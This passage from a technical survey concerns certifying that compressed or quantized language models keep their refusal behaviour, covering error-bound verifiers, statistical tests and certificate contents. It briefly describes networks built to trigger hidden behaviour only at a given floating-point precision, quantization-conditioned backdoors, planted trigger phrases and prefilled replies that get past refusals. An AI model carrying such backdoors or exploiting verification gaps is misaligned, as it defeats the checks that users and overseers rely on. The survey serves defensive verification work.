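The simplest approach is to calculate the range of each network's output and subtract. For neuron B in the example, the original's range is 0 to 0.65 and the quantized version's is 0 to 0.75, so subtraction puts the difference anywhere between −0.65 and 0.75. This is far too wide, because it allows the two networks to receive different inputs. QEBVerif follows the difference itself through the layers:

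1. It calculates the range of every neuron in both networks.
2. It calculates the difference between the two inputs, which represent the same image slightly differently.
3. It carries the difference through a layer's weights. If **δ** is the range of the incoming difference and **S** the range of the original's activations, the new difference lies within

$$\widetilde{\mathbf{W}}\boldsymbol{\delta} + (\widetilde{\mathbf{W}}-\mathbf{W})\mathbf{S} + \Delta\mathbf{b} \pm \xi$$

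   where **W** and **W̃** are the original and rounded weights, Δ**b** is the change in the biases and ξ is half a rounding step.

4. It carries the difference through the activation function. The original cuts values off only at zero, while the quantized network also has an upper limit, which gives 18 combinations to handle.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 up to the last layer and compares the result with ε.

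For neuron B with an exact input, the weight error contributes 0.10 times a number between 0 and 1. Rounding the result to the nearest quarter changes it by at most 0.125 in either direction. The difference therefore lies between −0.125 and 0.225, an interval a quarter as wide as the one subtraction gave.

If the final range fits within ±ε, the tool has proved the bound. If it doesn't fit, the bound may still hold, so the tool gives an exact description of both networks to an integer-programming solver. In the tests that used both stages, the range calculation alone settled 60.2% of the tasks, and the full method settled 88.6% within an hour each.

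For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds only the output for the label that the original network chose, which doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. In the example, rounding the weights never moves A by more than 0.20, so a bound of 0.25 on A would hold even though the network switches to B. Guaranteeing the label also requires bounds on the competing outputs, tight enough that the combined movement of the chosen output and any competitor is smaller than the margin between them.

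*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) presents the newest method, which describes ranges of values with zonotopes, shapes that record which values depend on the same source of uncertainty. For the two smallest sets of inputs tested, a refined version of the method took less time than QEBVerif's symbolic version and gave error bounds 70–85% narrower. QEBVerif's bounds were tighter for larger sets. The test networks came from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark and had only about 300 neurons each.

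### Verified networks that misbehave when run

Most verification tools reason about real numbers, but computers usually run the original network in floating point. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can invalidate a proof. They found inputs to a trained network that contradicted a verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks that made a second kind of verifier give wrong results.

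Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give simple examples of the cause. The expression 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which can't store 2^24 + 1 exactly. Changing the order of operations can also change the result. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to trigger hidden behaviour only at a certain precision or order of operations. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. The attack resembles the quantization-conditioned backdoors described earlier, except that the weights never change.

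Calculating more precisely during verification does not help, because the proof would still describe a different calculation from the one that runs. Szász and colleagues suggest that fixed-point arithmetic could solve this. Integer addition gives the same total in any order if nothing overflows, so bit-precise proofs about integer-only networks avoid the problem. However, most compressed language models are not integer-only, because the software converts the stored integers back into floating-point numbers.

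QEBVerif is also exposed to this problem because it treats the original network as if it computed with real numbers, and it calculates its own bounds with 32-bit floating-point numbers.

A proof about a floating-point build would therefore have to cover the software as well as the weights. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that common file formats for exchanging networks leave out details needed for verification, so researchers verify the program code instead. The weights can also differ between copies made without any tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports a trial in which repeating one quantization in different computing environments produced three different files, none identical to the published one. A proof about one of these files would not automatically apply to the others.

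### The gap in size

The table compares the larger quantized networks in these studies with a model of one billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

| Method | Parameters | Result | Times smaller than one billion |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| SMT solver, Henzinger and colleagues | 52,650 | 54 of 97 cases settled at the largest pixel change | 19,000 |
| QEBVerif, both stages | about 670,000 | 88.6% of tasks settled across all networks tested | 1,500 |
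| QEBVerif, ranges only | about 3.96 million | 27 of 150 bounds proved at 8 bits | 250 |

An 8-billion-parameter model is about 2,000 times as large as the largest network in the table, and a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 is about 250,000 times as large.

The range method's main obstacle is that its ranges widen as errors pass through more and larger layers, and a bound that is too wide proves nothing useful. At 8 bits, the average width of the output difference was 1.02 for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and 6.20 for one with four layers of 1,024. Computing time is a smaller problem. The largest network took 274 seconds per task, and if time rose in proportion to size, a billion-parameter network of the same design would take about 19 hours. Between the two largest networks, however, time rose faster than size, with six times the parameters taking 13 times as long.

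Some theorems about quantization do apply at any size, because they concern the method instead of a particular network. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) bounds the error of OPTQ, another name for GPTQ. When a stabilizing term in the algorithm is small, the bound for one column of weights **w**, rounded to **q** with step δ, is approximately

$$\lVert \mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{X}\mathbf{q}\rVert_2 \le \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\mathbf{X}\rVert_F$$

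where **X** holds the calibration inputs and ‖**X**‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares. This limits the total error of one layer on text that the developer already has. It doesn't cover a new prompt or show whether the error falls along the refusal direction.

Researchers have used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to verify results about quantized networks. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) includes 969 Lean-checked theorem declarations about the average squared error of layer-by-layer methods, many of them auxiliary. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) warns that a proof accepted by Lean does not show that the quantizer in use matches the one in the theorem.

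### Attention, normalization and long replies

Most language models are transformers, and even a tiny transformer raises problems that the image classifiers above do not. The classifiers' layers multiply activations by fixed weights, and their activation functions consist of straight segments. A transformer's attention also multiplies activations by each other. If two values each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, which is twice as wide a range. Attention then applies an exponential, which turns an uncertainty of ±1 in a score into a factor of 2.7 in either direction. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that existing methods enclose these operations in simpler shapes, which makes them fast but often causes false alarms. Their own method is more precise but slower.

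Normalization is hard to bound because it divides a set of activations by their overall size. Suppose a layer has a single activation *z*, between 1 and 2. Dividing *z* by its own size always gives 1, but a range calculation that treats the numerator and denominator separately allows anything from 0.5 to 2. Tracking how the two are connected is possible here, but much harder when thousands of activations affect the same divisor.

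Current work on verifying transformers mostly has narrower aims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check properties of small circuits extracted from a model, such as whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short reference program. It does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. None of the studies described here proves a property of a complete quantized language model.

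Long replies are also harder to verify, and tighter bounds would only partly solve this. Unlike an image classifier, which runs once per image, a language model runs again for every token. Whenever the bounds can't rule out a second choice of token, the proof has to follow both continuations, so twenty such places give more than a million possible replies. With random sampling, almost any token is possible at every step, so a proof would have to bound the probability of a bad reply instead of excluding it. Proving something about the first token alone would be much easier, but like the first-token margins described earlier, it wouldn't cover the rest of the reply.

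## What a certificate of preserved safety would have to state

Solvers cannot yet handle a complete quantized language model, so a certificate of preserved safety would have to rely on samples, bounds that need no solver, or both. Anyone writing a certificate must first decide what "preserved" means. The table lists four possible definitions, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Guarantee | What it rules out | Can the build improve? | What an unsafe original passes on |
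|---|---|---|---|
| Identical replies | Any change | No | Every harmful reply |
| Close next-token distributions | Large changes in probability at any one token | Slightly | Nearly all its harmful behaviour |
| The build refuses whatever the original refuses | Any lost refusal | Yes, by refusing more | Permission to answer whatever the original answered |
| A refusal rate at most a stated amount below the original's | A large net loss of refusals | Yes | Its own rate, as the standard |

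Even an unchanged model can give different replies when it is run again. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B with nothing changed, then with different software, fewer graphics cards and older hardware. Each time, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores on 25,282 questions changed. Speculative decoding, with the compressed model proposing tokens and the original checking them, can reproduce the original's distribution of replies exactly, apart from such rounding noise. But the original then has to stay in memory, which defeats the usual purpose of compression.

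A compressed model can have next-token distributions close to the original's and still answer requests that the original refused. In the earlier example, a total variation of 0.04 changed the most likely opening word from "I" to "Sure", and at temperature 0 that can change the whole reply.

"The build refuses whatever the original refuses" is a relational property, meaning it describes two models together. A build that refuses every request satisfies it, so the certificate would also have to state that the build answers the harmless requests the original answers. Even mild compression can break the refusal property. Kaya's 8-bit builds lost some refusals and gained others, although no overall rate shifted significantly. Under random sampling, a model refuses each request with some probability, so the guarantee would have to limit how far compression can lower that probability for each prompt.

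A limit on the change in refusal rate allows such swaps, and researchers can test it with ordinary sets of prompts. But the limit is relative to the original, so if the original refuses 60% of harmful requests, a build that refuses 59% stays within a one-point limit. A certificate can also set a fixed ceiling, such as harmful replies to at most 1% of requests.

### From one token to a whole reply

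If a tester could bound the total variation between the two models' whole replies, the same number would limit the change in the chance of a refusal. Let *P* be the original's distribution over replies of up to *L* tokens and *Q* the build's, with *p* and *q* their next-token distributions. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Bigl[\mathrm{TV}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t}),\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

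where *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the text before token *t*, drawn from the original's replies. The proof imagines the two models sharing the writing:

1. Let the original write the first *t* tokens and the build write the rest. With *t* = 0 the build writes everything, and with *t* = *L* the original does.
2. Raising *t* by one changes the writer of a single token. The text before it still comes from the original, and the build still continues from whatever follows. The distribution of replies therefore moves by at most the expected total variation at that token.
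3. Going from *t* = 0 to *t* = *L* takes *L* such moves, and the total distance cannot exceed their sum.

If the expected total variation is 0.01 at every step, the bound is 0.05 for five tokens and 1 for a hundred. A bound of 1 is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. At 0.04 per step, the bound reaches 1 after 25 tokens.

The bound improves slightly if the total variation is at most 0.01 after every possible prefix, not just on average. The two models can then be made to agree on each token at least 99% of the time, and so on a whole 100-token reply at least 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37% of the time. This lowers the bound from 1 to 0.63, which is still far too weak to guarantee that refusals are preserved.

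The bound is pessimistic because it counts every change of wording as a complete change of reply, so a high value is not evidence of harm. A tester also has to measure the total variation along the original model's replies to harmful requests, because an average over Wikipedia text does not bound the variation on those replies.

Total variation is also a poor guide to rare harms. If the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, a bound of 0.05 allows the build to do so 501 times in 10,000. Limiting the ratio of probabilities would be much stricter. If no next-token probability could rise by more than 1% of its value, no 100-token reply could become more than 1.01<sup>100</sup> = 2.7 times as likely. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) develops a related idea, capping the probability of each reply in a forbidden set by bounding the model's divergence from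 a reference model that stays on permitted topics. Ordinary rounding guarantees no such cap. It can raise a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000 while barely changing total variation.

### Why the opening is not enough

A five-token bound is tempting because a chat model's first few words often determine whether it refuses. A bound of 0.05 would mean that the build's chance of opening with a refusal is at most five percentage points lower than the original's.

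But a reply's opening does not always determine whether the rest is harmful, as Kaya's forced-start replies showed. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports a reply from Llama-3.2-3B that called bank robbery a serious crime, then described common tactics "solely for educational purposes". Under a certificate that covered only the opening words, such a reply would count as a refusal.

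Reasoning models postpone the decision further, and even the end of their reasoning may not show whether the final answer will be safe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models on programming tasks. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of failing it in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a request to continue toxic text, the answer was similarly risky in only 5.8% and 3.0% of cases.

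A user who can write the start of the model's reply also bypasses the bound. Those words become part of the prompt, so the tester would have to measure again, starting after them.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a build gives no harmful reply in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

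$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 300 clean trials limit the failure rate to about 1%, and 3,000 limit it to 0.1%. A two-sided interval gives about 3.7/*n* instead. In one test of Phi-4 by Nazeri and colleagues, the budget of 1,000 generated tokens paid for only about a dozen replies. None was harmful, but the interval still allowed a harmful rate of 26%.

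The trials have to cover the same range of prompts as the claim. Sending one prompt 300 times gives a bound on the failure rate for that prompt only. Sending 300 rewordings of ten requests gives less evidence about requests in general than sending 300 different requests would.

Comparing two models takes a different calculation. On each prompt, the build can lose a refusal (−1), gain one (+1) or leave the outcome unchanged (0). If *c* is the share of prompts whose label changes, the variance of the average shift is about *c*/*n*, as Kübler and colleagues derive for accuracy. A 95% interval that extends a distance *d* on either side of the estimate therefore needs about

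$$n \approx c\left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2$$

prompts. With 10% of labels changing and a half-width of one percentage point, that is about 3,800. If 18% of labels change, as in some of Kaya's 4-bit builds, it is about 6,900.

### Showing that a build is no worse

Most comparisons test whether two rates differ. That puts the burden of proof in the wrong place for a certificate, since a test that is too small will usually find no difference. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the build is worse by at least a margin Δ, which the tester fixes in advance. The build passes only if the data contradict that assumption. At the usual 5% error rate, the condition is

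$$\text{observed loss} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}} < \Delta$$

Suppose the original refuses 960 of 1,000 harmful requests and the build refuses 955, having lost 30 of the original's refusals and gained 25 new ones. The difference is not significant in an ordinary paired test. The left side of the condition is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 percentage points, so the build passes if the margin is set at two points and fails if it is set at one. With 200 requests and the same proportions, the difference is still not significant, but the left side rises to 3.2 points and the build fails at either margin.

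Kübler and colleagues test for damage, and they acknowledge that a model which passes may still be slightly worse. Their method is sensitive enough to have flagged a 0.79-point drop in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy when the cache and attention ran in 8-bit floating point. To save computing time, they suggest dropping questions whose answers rarely change. Nearly halving one test this way kept 86% of the changed answers for a 4-bit build. This works well for finding damage, but a certificate would have to account for the 14% of changed answers that the shorter test misses.

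Kaya set a margin of five points in either direction. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B met it under a forced start according to the judge's labels, with a 90% interval from −3.0 to +3.0. The interval from human labels was wider, from −9.1 to +10.7, mostly because people had labelled far fewer replies, so the same build did not meet the margin on those labels.

A build that has lost no safety can still fail the test by chance. With 3,800 prompts, 10% of labels changing and a margin of one percentage point, such a build passes only about 62% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 6,200 prompts. If the certificate covers ten languages separately and each has an independent 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only about 11% of the time.

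Setting the margin requires a judgement about how much added harm is acceptable, which statistics alone cannot provide. For a service that receives a million harmful requests a year, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 10,000 more harmful replies. Losses can also accumulate when someone quantizes a model, prunes the result and then compresses its cache. If each version is compared only with the one before, the rate of harmful replies could rise by up to a point at every stage without failing a test. Each version therefore has to be compared with the original model.

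### What existing certificates cover

Recent work on certifying language models mostly concerns one model at a time. Nazeri and colleagues treat the possible replies to a prompt as branches of a tree. Their method searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply. Such a bound can show that harmful replies are possible but not that they are rare. For the question about robbing a bank, ordinary sampling from Llama-3.2-3B found no harmful reply, but the search proved that the chance of one was at least 1.3 in a million at one setting.

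Wadhwa and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable reply. If their search has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 0.60 and unacceptable ones with 0.25, the replies that make up the remaining 0.15 could be either, so the probability of an acceptable reply is between 0.60 and 0.75. They applied this method to five models with up to 70 billion parameters, using replies of at most 32 tokens. It took about two minutes per prompt on two of the three tasks.

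Subtracting two such ranges would rarely certify a build. On the toxicity task, Qwen3-4B's range averaged 0.684 to 0.908. If a build had exactly the same range, its chance of an acceptable reply could still be up to 22 percentage points lower than the original's. Searching both models' replies together might give a tighter bound, as tracking the difference between two networks did for small classifiers.

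Each of these bounds applies to a single prompt. To make a claim about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw 300 at random from a defined set and calculate an interval for the share that are risky. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for defining such sets. A short program can describe, for example, random multi-turn conversations that move between related harmful questions. The language can also express relational properties such as fairness, where one model receives prompts that differ only in the social group mentioned. Certifying preserved safety would instead involve giving the same prompt to the original and compressed models.

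| Work | Compares two models? | Main gap for certifying a build |
|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | No | The new bound limits harm only from below |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | No | Short replies, temperature 1 only |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Not in its fairness example | The user must supply the prompts and the judge |
| *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* | Yes | The reference is not the uncompressed original |
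| Kübler and colleagues | Yes | Tests accuracy, and for damage only |
| Kaya | Yes | Three small models, replies of 128 tokens |

European regulation already has a standard for comparing one model's safety with another's. The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets companies that sign it treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Such models can be exempt from a requirement to publish safety summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

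The chapter sets three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm. The model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or minor gains in capability that add no material risk. And the company must not know of any other difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that it could foresee would materially raise the risk.

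The condition on scores would do little to protect refusals if the benchmarks measured dangerous capabilities. Compression usually lowers such scores, so a build could meet the condition even after losing most of its refusals. The condition on known differences could catch the loss, but only if somebody had measured it. The chapter does guard against accumulating losses, because a model released after the chapter's publication can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full risk assessment itself.

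### Chosen prompts and planted behaviour

A statistical certificate holds for prompts drawn at random from a stated source, but attackers choose their prompts. Suppose one prompt in a million from that source gets a harmful reply from the build. A test with 3,000 prompts would miss it 99.7% of the time, and the certificate's 0.1% limit on the failure rate would still be correct. Yet someone who knew that prompt could get a harmful reply at every attempt.

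Planted behaviour is the extreme case, because a random sample of ordinary requests has almost no chance of containing a trigger phrase like the one in Liu and Yan's agents. Testing the original model does not help either. An attacker who knew the test prompts could also train the model to pass them. Testers can prevent that by drawing new prompts after the build is final, but this would not reveal the phrase. For this risk, a certificate would also have to record who made the original model and who compressed it.

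### What the certificate has to fix

A measured refusal rate belongs to a particular arrangement of files, software and prompts. A usable certificate would need at least these details:

- A cryptographic hash of the original and of the build. This is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes if anything in the file does.
- The software version, hardware and batch settings. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7% in vLLM, against 57.2% for the original. They suspect a bug in vLLM, because spot checks in other software found a much smaller drop.
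- The precision of the KV cache, and whether the server discards any entries.
- The sampling settings and the number of attempts. If the chance of a harmful reply rises from 1% to 2% per attempt, it rises from about 10% to 18% over ten attempts.
- The chat template, including any text that it inserts automatically. Kaya had to fix the date in Llama's template to keep runs comparable.
- The maximum reply length. The judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that Kaya's limit cut off, but on only 12.9% of those that ended before it.
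- The source of the prompts and the languages, with a separate result for each language.
- The judge and its measured error.

The judge's error changes what the margin means. If a judge detects a share *s* of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, and both shares are the same for the two models, then

$$\text{measured shift} = (s-f)\times\text{true shift}$$

If a judge finds half the harmful replies, roughly as Kaya's did for Qwen2.5-3B, and raises no false alarms, a true increase of two points will be measured as one point. Two people who labelled 587 replies for *SafeStart* without knowing the experimental condition agreed on 97.3% of them, so their labels give a firm standard for checking a judge. When the same study reran the original models with the prompts in a different order, the rate of harmful replies changed by as much as 2.75 points, so a one-point margin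 would require averaging over several runs.

A certificate with these details could read: "With 95% confidence, in each listed language, this build's refusal rate on harmful requests from the stated source is at most one percentage point below the original's. Its refusal rate on harmless requests is at most one percentage point above the original's. Both results apply to the listed software and settings, and allow for the judge's measured error."

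Testing ten languages, with 3,800 harmful and 3,800 harmless requests in each, would require 152,000 replies from the two models. Prasad and Pal's judges labelled more than twice that number, so computing power is less of an obstacle than the shortage of suitable prompts. MultiJail has 315 harmful requests in each of its ten languages, which would give a half-width of about 3.5 points if 10% of labels change.
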